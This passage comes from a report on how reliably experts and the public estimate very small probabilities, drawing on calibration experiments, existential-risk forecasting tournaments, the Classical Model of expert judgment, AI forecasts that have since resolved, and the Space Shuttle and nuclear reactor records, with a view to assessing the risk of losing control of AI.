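| Odds the students gave | Errors if well calibrated | Actual errors | Actual errors as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100:1 | 1% | 27% | 27 |
| 1,000:1 | 0.1% | 19% | 190 |
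| 10,000:1 | 0.01% | 13% | 1,300 |
| 1,000,000:1 or longer | 0.0001% | 10% | 100,000 |

Students were right more often at odds of a million to one than at a hundred to one, so the long odds carried some information. But the error rate fell by less than two thirds when the odds were 10,000 times longer. If a panel of experts behaved like this, a regulator could learn from its numbers which of two accidents the experts thought less likely, but very little about how much less likely.

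The researchers then repeated the experiment with more instruction. They gave a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, handed out a chart for converting between them, explained calibration and urged the students to aim for it. This helped a little. The students now gave odds of 50:1 or more on about a third of the questions, down from more than half, but only 83% of those answers were right, when at least 98% should have been. Answers at a million to one were right 96% of the time instead of 90%, but a 4% error rate is still 40,000 times what those odds imply. Another experiment used general-knowledge questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970, and answers at a million to one were right 94% of the time.

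To test whether "a million to one" was just the students' way of saying "sure", the researchers offered them a game for real money. The terms favoured anyone whose odds were accurate or too cautious and worked against anyone overconfident. Most participants were eager to play, and they lost sizeable sums, which the researchers returned afterwards. Their eagerness shows that they believed they were very likely to be right, but it is weaker evidence that any of them would have staked a million dollars to win one.

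Slovic and colleagues attribute much of the overconfidence to assumptions that people don't notice they are making. Thirty per cent of participants gave odds above 50:1 to the false claim that homicide is more common than suicide. They may have found homicides easier to recall and assumed they were therefore more common.

In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of earlier research, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) warn that if many people answer the same few questions, one misleading question like this can produce a large share of the errors. This is less of a worry with 106 questions. Misleading questions also affect the size of the overconfidence more than its existence, because someone who is really a million to one sure has allowed for the chance that the question is misleading. A panel on AI answers only a handful of questions, and if one of them is misleading, every member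 may make the same mistake.

### From students to trained experts

Experts on a panel know more about their subject than students answering quiz questions, take longer and have a professional reputation to protect. The questions also differ. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) found that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when they attribute uncertainty to a lack of knowledge rather than to chance. Anyone could look up the circulation of a magazine in 1970, so people may give longer odds on it than on a question about the future. This difference is only partly reassuring about AI forecasts, because uncertainty about AI is also mostly a lack of knowledge.

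Expertise alone doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it, which would have a 1 in 128 chance of happening if the engineers were well calibrated and their errors independent.

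People give ranges that are too narrow even for probabilities far less extreme than one in a million. Across many experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, between 20% and 50% of true values fall outside it. Expert panels give ranges of this kind for accident frequencies.

Weather forecasters are the main exception in that review. They were quite well calibrated, and most had spent several years giving probabilities. The reviewers could not tell whether training, experience or the type of quantity explained how well forecasters did on quantities such as the next day's temperature. Forecasters also make predictions every day and soon learn whether it rained, whereas an AI panel gets no such feedback about loss of control. Even a good record with 10% and 70% chances of rain is little evidence that someone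 can judge a one-in-a-million chance.

Experts would have to be far better calibrated than the students for their long odds to be accurate. If they were wrong a thousand times less often than the students at odds of a million to one, they would still be wrong 40 to 100 times more often than those odds imply. It would still be a mistake to multiply a panel's estimate by 100,000 on the basis of the students' error rate.

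### A percentage or "1 in X"

The students used extreme numbers too freely. Other people seem to avoid such numbers until somebody offers them. The evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe. (Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range forecasting questions.)

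The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and 5% for extinction from any cause. The organisers then went back to the same sample, showed them ten events with known probabilities, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

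A 2% risk spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100 is about 260 in a million per year, and a 1 in 30 million risk is about one in 2.3 billion per year. The same sample therefore put the annual risk of extinction at about 260 times the one-in-a-million figure or less than a two-thousandth of it, depending on how the organisers asked the question.

The survey doesn't show what caused the drop, because the wording and the examples changed together. People who fill in a percentage may rarely think of going below 1%, and "1 in X" removes that obstacle. The examples may have taught participants what small numbers mean, or just suggested small numbers to write down. Some participants may also have taken being asked again as a hint that their first answer was too high. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could show the examples to some people who answer in percentages, ask others for "1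 in X" without examples, and vary how rare the examples are.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, described a partial test in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When his team removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant "less likely than anything you have mentioned", which is a ranking, not a probability.

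Small numbers in the problem itself can also lower estimates. People judge an outcome less likely after learning that each pathway to it has a low probability. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of this effect. A few such people would usually affect a median less than a mean, so the drop in the tournament's survey probably reflects a broader shift.

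Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by the format than the public, because most of the experts had a view about extinction before anyone asked them and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that a much weaker one would still matter. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, or about 49 in a million per year. If the "1 in X" format with examples lowered their answers a thousandfold, compared with 600,000-fold for the public, their estimate would become about one in 20 million per year. When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, his institute had not yet tried this format on either group.

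People in senior positions don't necessarily have good intuitions about very low probabilities. Karger recalls an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and suggested about 15%.

### Why people also overestimate rare dangers

In a 1978 study, Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and two colleagues asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters about 41 causes of death in the United States. The researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and asked them to estimate annual deaths from the other 40 causes. Participants usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated the rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents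 killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many.

Slovic and colleagues explain many of the individual errors by availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A later study of two newspapers supports this. After allowing for the true death rates, people's estimates correlated with the number of deaths reported at 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. The researchers add that the newspapers may equally have been following their readers' interests.

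People can overestimate rare dangers, as in the death-toll study, and still be too quick to call something one in a million, as in the 1977 results, if their estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The death-toll study starts with events known to be rare and looks at people's estimates of them, while the odds experiments start with people's estimates and look at how often they are wrong.

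Suppose there are 1,000 types of accident. 900 of them have a yearly probability of one in a thousand, and the other 100 have a yearly probability of one in a million. An expert classifies 90% of each group correctly and mistakes the rest for the other group. The expert therefore rates ten of the 100 rarer types at one in a thousand, which makes the average estimate for those 100 about one in ten thousand, a hundred times too high. But the expert also rates 180 types at one in a million, and half of those really have a probability of one in a thousand. The average probability of the 180 is therefore about one in two thousand, 500 times higher than the expert's estimate.

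A regulator knows only the estimate, and so needs to know how likely the accidents called one in a million really are. That depends on the mix of rare and common accidents. If 900 of the accidents were the rare kind and 100 the common kind, those called one in a million would on average be about 13 times as likely as stated. A general tendency to exaggerate rare dangers therefore doesn't make a stated one in a million a safe upper limit.

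Availability could bias an AI panel's estimates in either direction. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. In the 1970s, leading researchers drew attention to remote risks from recombinant DNA and soon regretted it, as speculation spread and the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors in a murder case likewise seemed to take the possibility of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match. Anyone who thinks films and news stories have inflated estimates of AI risk can cite this research.

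But people also struggle to imagine disasters that have never happened. In a 1962 study that Slovic and colleagues quote, residents of flood plains tended to treat the largest recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. An AI expert who has seen only contained incidents could make the same mistake.

An elicitation records only what experts say, and what people say about a rare event may not match how they act on it. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* reports that immediately after a suicide bombing, people thought the risk had fallen but behaved more cautiously.

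### What one talk changed

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 measured how a single discussion of AI risk changed people's estimates (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

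About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. Among those who had heard only a little about the topic before, 60% raised their answer and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their answer and two lowered it, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend. Participants also became more confident in their answers, although the event gave them no way to check whether the new answers were better.

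These figures are weak evidence about public opinion, because people chose to come to a talk with an alarming title, and half of them didn't complete both surveys. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the speaker and the moderator ran it. The researchers acknowledge the self-selection, the missing answers and the possible social pressure.

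The survey is also useless for very low estimates, because its lowest bracket was "under 5%". Someone who put the risk at one in a million would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 4%. The change among newcomers is still relevant to elicitation, because organisers brief their panels before asking for numbers. A panel drawn from several disciplines will include people who are new to AI risk, and their estimates may depend on who gives the briefing.

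### Ways to improve very small estimates

Researchers have tried a few remedies, mostly at ordinary probabilities. Instruction helped the students in the 1977 study only slightly. In the 1978 study, explaining the sources of bias and asking participants to avoid them didn't work. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later had more success by giving people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Almost all the improvement came after the first session, which suggests that people had learned to make all their numbers less extreme. The improvement did not carry over to some other probability tasks.

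Changing the question format can create new problems when the event is rare. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes work with medical specialists on cancer of the oesophagus. Asking the specialists to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics hardly worked, because few people in the Netherlands have the disease and they struggled to imagine that many. Questions framed as lotteries took too long, and the specialists found many of the situations too rare or too unethical to think about.

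Paying for accuracy is another option. Karger's team divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group just gave forecasts, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. The questions were short-run, though, and money is a weak incentive at very small probabilities. Under the Brier score, a standard scoring rule based on squared errors, someone who says one in a thousand when the truth is one in a million loses on average only about a millionth of a point, or a tenth of a cent if a point is worth $1,000.

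Reference events look more promising. Karger demonstrated them during the interview by asking Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then changed the answer to one in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000. The true figure for stings is around one in 50,000. Karger cautioned that nobody yet knew whether such examples help on average or only pull people towards the numbers shown.

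*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a 2022 report by Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, had already listed the choice of elicitation tools among the problems to solve. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, and his co-authors also ask how far their methods can improve estimates of rare, high-impact events. By September 2024, Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low and middling probabilities. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether the difference would last.

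Experiments on how people judge extreme probabilities need questions with known answers, such as how many people die from lightning or falling fridges. Karger suggests working up to harder questions, such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning fifty years from now. Past data still help with that question, but technology may change the rate.

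## How experts and very low estimates fared once the answers were known

The largest record of how well specialists judge uncertain quantities in their own field comes from Cooke's Classical Model, because every panel that uses it also answers seed questions, whose answers can be checked. AI forecasters now have a record too, but it is shorter. For estimates as low as one in 100,000, the evidence comes mainly from engineering, where one can compare earlier estimates with the number of spacecraft lost and reactor cores melted.

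### How the Classical Model scores an expert

The organisers start by writing seed questions that resemble the ones they want answered. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes a nearly ideal case. In November 2019, a panel estimates what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. As seed questions, it also estimates the shares for 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization will publish a month later. Often no such data exist. One study concerned a new combination of parasite and oyster species, so its organisers had to ask about other combinations. A panel on loss of control would be in a similar position, because its seed questions could only be about lesser events.

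For each question, the expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest interval over the long run, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the highest. The organisers count where the true values actually fell and calculate

2*M* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

where *M* is the number of seed questions, *s*ᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the expected share. The result is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The expert's *statistical accuracy* score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, get a result at least this large. The organisers read it off a standard curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

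| True values in the four intervals, out of ten | Result of the formula | Statistical accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

With ten questions, the best possible score is 0.83, because a perfect match would require half a true value to fall in the lowest interval. Hanea and Nane built the second row from the first by changing four of the expert's middle values to equal the true values. The expert has improved, but the score drops by half because the formula counts a true value equal to the middle value as falling below it. They therefore advise against reading much into differences between good scores. A score below 0.05 is more meaningful. In the third row, for example, six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only one.

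An expert could score well for accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an *information* score. For each question, the analyst takes the range covering all the panel's answers, extends it by a tenth at each end, and measures how far the expert's distribution differs from one spread evenly over that extended range. On a question about a percentage, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.21, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

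An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the analyst can set it to zero if accuracy falls below a cutoff. Suppose one expert has an accuracy of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55, another has 0.39 and 1.21, and a third has 0.002 and 2. Without a cutoff, the first two get about half the weight each and the third gets less than half a percent. Sounding sure can't make up for accuracy this low. The third expert would need an information score of more than 200 to match the others, and the highest among the 322 experts in studies before 2006 was 3.81.

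### What the scores have shown

Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate. If all had been well calibrated, about 95% should have passed at the usual 0.05 threshold. Hanea and Nane report a similar result for the earlier studies, where 73% of the experts scored below 0.05. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the set that began in 2006 to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and about three quarters of the experts failed.

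Panels did much better than their individual members. Hanea and Nane looked at 222 pooled estimates from 74 studies, some weighting experts equally and others by performance, and only 6.7% scored below 0.05. We would expect this from a linear pool, because when overconfident experts disagree, their narrow ranges lie in different places, and the average of their distributions is wider and contains the truth more often.

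It is harder to tell whether performance weights improve on equal weights, because the questions that the panel met to answer rarely get an answer, and comparing the two on the seed questions that determined the weights would favour performance weighting. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore calculated weights from 80% of a study's seed questions and scored both methods on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for ten questions). Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. In the extended set, Cooke and colleagues found the same in 42 of 49 studies.

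The combined score multiplies accuracy by information. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting on information but lower on accuracy, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 on the held-out questions in the 49 studies. Its ranges were much narrower, which seems worth the small loss of accuracy to someone who wants to know how fast an ice sheet will melt. A regulator who wants to be sure that an upper limit on a catastrophe is not too low has less reason to accept that loss, and might sensibly prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

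Earlier tests were less favourable. As Colson and Cooke recount, Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

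Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and gave an example with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, and the coin lands on each side equally often, so they deserve equal weight. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, so the pool gives heads a probability of 68% when the toss to be predicted is a tail. Over ten tosses, this makes the pool look about a hundred times worse than it is. The bias is real and is a reason to discount the unfavourable tests, but it isn't evidence that performance weighting works.

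Another objection is that experts differ in accuracy mostly by luck. One may have been tired, or may have happened to know about the topics in the seed questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers to each question among the panel members within each study, and repeated this a thousand times. The resulting imaginary experts differed only by chance. If differences between real experts were also only noise, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that the differences may be only noise in about a fifth of panels.

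This is good evidence that some experts are persistently better than others at expressing uncertainty, but weaker evidence for any particular set of weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, removing three questions moved several experts' weights from zero to one. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both these validation studies, so one might want more tests from outsiders, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculations.

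The same data also count against averaging experts' quantiles, a shortcut for combining their judgments. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a range both experts consider unlikely. Colson and Cooke report that this method failed the 0.05 test in 18 of the 33 studies. It concentrates probability slightly more than geometric pooling does, so its failures are also a reason for caution about geometric pooling, though they don't test it directly.

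### From the 95% quantile to one in a million

If a panel on loss of control passes all of this and its experts score well on fifteen seed questions, their estimates of ordinary uncertain quantities would deserve some trust. The scores would add very little credibility to their estimate of a one-in-a-million event, because they do not depend on what the experts believe about extremes.

The accuracy score depends only on which of the four intervals contains the true value, so a true value just above the expert's 95% quantile counts as the same miss as one a thousand times higher. The expert gives no estimates beyond the 5% and 95% quantiles, so the analyst has to fill in the rest. The standard method spreads the top 5% of probability evenly up to the end of the extended interval and assigns zero probability beyond that.

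For an accident frequency, this convention can matter more than the expert's answers. An expert might give 10^-8, 10^-6 and 10^-4 as the three quantiles for the yearly frequency. If the analyst fills in the distribution by the Classical Model's method on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 1.8 × 10^-5 and no frequency above 2.5 × 10^-4 is possible. With a bell curve on the same scale, as in the earlier example, the mean is 5 × 10^-5. If the expert privately sees a 2.5% chance that the frequency is as high as one in a hundred, the mean is about 2.6 × 10^-4. All three distributions have the same quantiles, so they would get the same accuracy score on any set of seed questions.

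Experts also struggle to express very small numbers in this format. Hanea and Nane note that someone estimating a tiny percentage may give 0% as the 5% quantile, which the mathematics does not allow. If further explanation doesn't help, the analyst usually adds a very small number such as 10^-8. This is harmless when the question is about vaccination rates, but if the purpose is to decide whether a risk is above or below 10^-6, the analyst is making up values in the range that matters.

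The seed questions also differ from questions about AI catastrophe in the kind of estimate they require. In nearly all Classical Model studies, experts estimate continuous quantities, such as concentrations and counts, and in hardly any do they estimate the probability that an event will happen. Cooke proposed a version for events, but it needs many more seed questions and the standard software does not include it. Hanea and Nane see no reason to think that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other. This is a concern for estimates of AI risk, which depend heavily on whether several safeguards would fail together.

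### AI forecasts that have resolved

The nearest equivalent to seed questions for AI is the set of short-range questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them were about AI's ability to solve competition maths problems (MATH), pass multiple-choice tests in many subjects (MMLU), answer questions about long texts (QuALITY) and win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

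| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A well-calibrated forecaster who gives events a 2.3% chance will see about one in 43 of them happen, so the olympiad result alone proves little. The same advances drove all four results, so they count as somewhere between one and four separate surprises. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities together, which gives about one in 32,000, would therefore overstate how unlikely the results were. Still, all four surprises were in the same direction, and the group with the best general forecasting record did worst.

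Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the true score on the MATH benchmark was far into the upper tail of forecasters' predictions. By the second year, the machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

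Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. In the tournament, the median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to be removing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. So one cannot correct an expert's forecast by applying a general rule that technology advances faster than expected.

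Forecasters did better in a more recent survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored one-year forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were too high on one programming benchmark (88% against an actual 81%) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%). They were less accurate about the consequences of AI progress. They expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons risk from medium to high, which it did.

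The errors were larger again over a slightly longer period. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked forecasts against the preceding 18 months. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other forecasts, and AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar award, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Company leaders were the main group that had expected too much progress, and they overestimated it only slightly. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on output and employment.

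LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by a Forecasting Research Institute panel, had put the Millennium question to 277 experts about a year before the event. They gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Many who gave low probabilities pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after a solution appears. Similar probabilities could therefore reflect different doubts, because some experts doubted AI's mathematical ability and others were partly forecasting the award procedure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewee said that this question had not felt harder than others, and that only accuracy can show whether a question was hard.

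Short-range accuracy did not show whose long-range estimates to trust, though the tournament's organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The least accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the most accurate quarter. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast the year about as well as people who expected it later.

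This may just mean that 38 questions are too few. Many of them were about things that barely changed or unlikely events that did not happen, and an algorithm that predicts no change beat the individual forecasters. People who expect nothing unusual do well on such a test, so it is a poor way to find out who would recognise an unusual danger. For now, a regulator cannot assume that low estimates of catastrophe are accurate when they come from the best short-range forecasters. The errors on AI progress do weaken low estimates that depend on AI remaining weak for decades. Someone who holds such an estimate and has repeatedly been surprised by how strong AI already is should raise it. Those errors give no such reason to someone who expects powerful AI and thinks people will keep control of it.

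### The Space Shuttle

All the AI forecasts with known outcomes concerned events that people considered at least a few percent likely. The best-known test of a far lower estimate came from NASA. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing seven people, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight ranged from about one in 100, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from management. Feynman pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

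The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two were lost, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, or about one flight in 68. With so few losses the true rate is uncertain, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 560 to one in 19. The probability of two or more losses would have been 39% if the risk per flight had been one in 100, and about one in a million if it had been one in 100,000.

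The engineers' success is a little less impressive than it looks, because Feynman asked them after *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. They also had an obvious starting point in the record of earlier rockets. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 launches, of which 121 had failed, or about one in 24. Special care might bring that down to one in 100. NASA later estimated that the earliest shuttle flights had carried a risk of around one in ten, so even one in 100 was too low for those flights.

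Management's figure had no comparable basis. NASA argued partly that the shuttle carried people, so its reliability had to be close to perfect, which treats a requirement as an estimate. In a later memoir, Feynman wrote that he had asked three engineers and their manager to write down, privately, the chance that a flight would fail because of the engines. The engineers' answers were around one in 200 or 300. The manager first wrote that nobody could quantify it, then said the engines were 100% reliable, and settled on one in 100,000 when Feynman pressed for the small remaining chance of failure. A formal elicitation that required reasons would have quickly exposed the figure's lack of basis, but it would have helped less if the manager had brought a long, mistaken calculation.

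### Core damage, calculated and counted

The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study combined failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts to estimate the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. A review panel warned in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The world's power reactors have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so if the estimate had applied to all of them, we would expect about one core melt.

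People count reactor core melts differently. Everyone includes Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but Fukushima can count as one or three because three reactors melted there. Critics of nuclear power also add partial melts at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

| What counts as one event | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of so many or more at one in 20,000 |
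| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An accident at a large plant | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| A melted reactor at a large plant | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| A melted reactor, including early partial melts | 9 | 1 in 2,200 | 0.0001% |

Depending on the row of the table, the record is either unsurprising under the calculation or almost impossible to reconcile with it. Defenders of the calculation would exclude more of the accidents, because the study analysed two American plants, Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed, and several of the early reactors were small or experimental. The United States alone has had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, an outcome that had a 22% chance if the calculation was right. Critics reply that every accident looks like a special case afterwards, and that excluding each design once it has failed would remove the accidents from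 any record.

The last column treats melts as independent, but the three at Fukushima had the same cause, a tsunami that flooded the plant's backup power. Counting accidents is therefore a fairer test of the calculation, though counting reactors is more useful to people living nearby, who want to know how much fuel can melt. The rate also depends on when the count ends. In March 2011, after about 14,500 reactor-years, the same three accidents gave a rate of one per 4,800 reactor-years, which has since fallen because there have been no more such accidents.

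On any of these counts, the study's estimate was too low by a factor of between three and nine, while NASA management's was too low by a factor of about 1,500. The difference favours calculating risk from measured parts, although the study also had a much easier probability to estimate. One in 20,000 is high enough that a few decades of operation provide some evidence about it. The calculated frequencies for newer designs are far lower. For the AP1000, an American reactor that entered service in 2018, the calculated core-damage frequency is about five in ten million per year, and the handful in operation have run for a few dozen reactor-years in total. Their record without core damage is consistent with that figure, but it would be equally consistent with one a thousand times higher.

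### Low estimates that nobody goes back to check

People learn about bad estimates from accidents, which makes the record look worse than it is. The commission looked for NASA's figures because a shuttle had exploded. If all 135 flights had landed safely, few people would have heard of the estimate of one in 100,000. It would still have been unconfirmed, because 135 safe flights only put the risk per flight below about 2%.

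If engineers made 10,000 estimates of one in 100,000 per year, each for a different dam, chemical plant or aircraft part, and every estimate was correct, there would still be about three accidents over 30 years. Investigators would find the one-in-100,000 estimate after each accident, and newspapers would conclude that engineers are badly overconfident. So bad luck is a reasonable defence of an estimate after a single accident at a single plant. It doesn't work for NASA management's figure, because if that figure were right, only about one shuttle programme in a million would lose two vehicles. It is also a weak defence for reactors, where the count covers the whole world's fleet and not only the plants that failed.

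The Classical Model and the tournaments avoid this problem by fixing the list of questions before anyone knows the answers. Researchers rarely check very low estimates this way, though in 2025 analysts did return to a nuclear panel's estimates of pipe breaks. A public register of very low estimates could help. With 10,000 independent estimates of one in a million per year, it would record about one event a century if all the estimates were right, but about ten in the first year if the true risks were closer to one in a thousand.

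## Rare-event estimates produced by nuclear elicitations

Since the 1980s, nuclear regulators have used expert panels to estimate the probabilities of very rare events, including strong earthquakes at reactor sites, volcanic activity under a planned waste repository, and the bursting of large reactor pipes. For the rarest of these events, the panels estimated probabilities near one in a hundred million a year, a hundred times below the one-in-a-million target.

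### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

Seismologists calculate the earthquake hazard at a site by adding up the contributions of all the places where an earthquake could start:

λ(*a*) = Σ νᵢ × P(shaking at the site exceeds *a* | earthquake in source *i*).

Here λ(*a*) is the average number of times a year that shaking exceeds level *a*, and νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes in source *i*. In coastal California, scientists can base both factors partly on observation. Large earthquakes are so uncommon on the US eastern seaboard that nobody fully understands where or why they start, and both factors therefore depend heavily on judgement.

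In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied reactor sites east of the Rocky Mountains for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, did its own study. *Imperfect science* (1997) reports that their median estimates generally agreed but their means did not. A National Research Council panel found that the studies ranked the sites in much the same order, but that Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher, often by a lot. A regulator could therefore use either study to identify the most exposed reactors, but not to determine how exposed they were.

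The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1992), which runs its own nuclear sites, looked into the causes and pointed to differences in how the two studies had questioned their experts, and to Livermore's larger set of ground-motion models, which covered a wider range of opinion. (A ground-motion model predicts how strongly a site shakes in an earthquake of a given size and distance.) At one site, Livermore's mean was sensitive to roughly the top tenth of the distribution. A DOE working group therefore advised against using either study's mean curve as the single hazard curve in a risk assessment.

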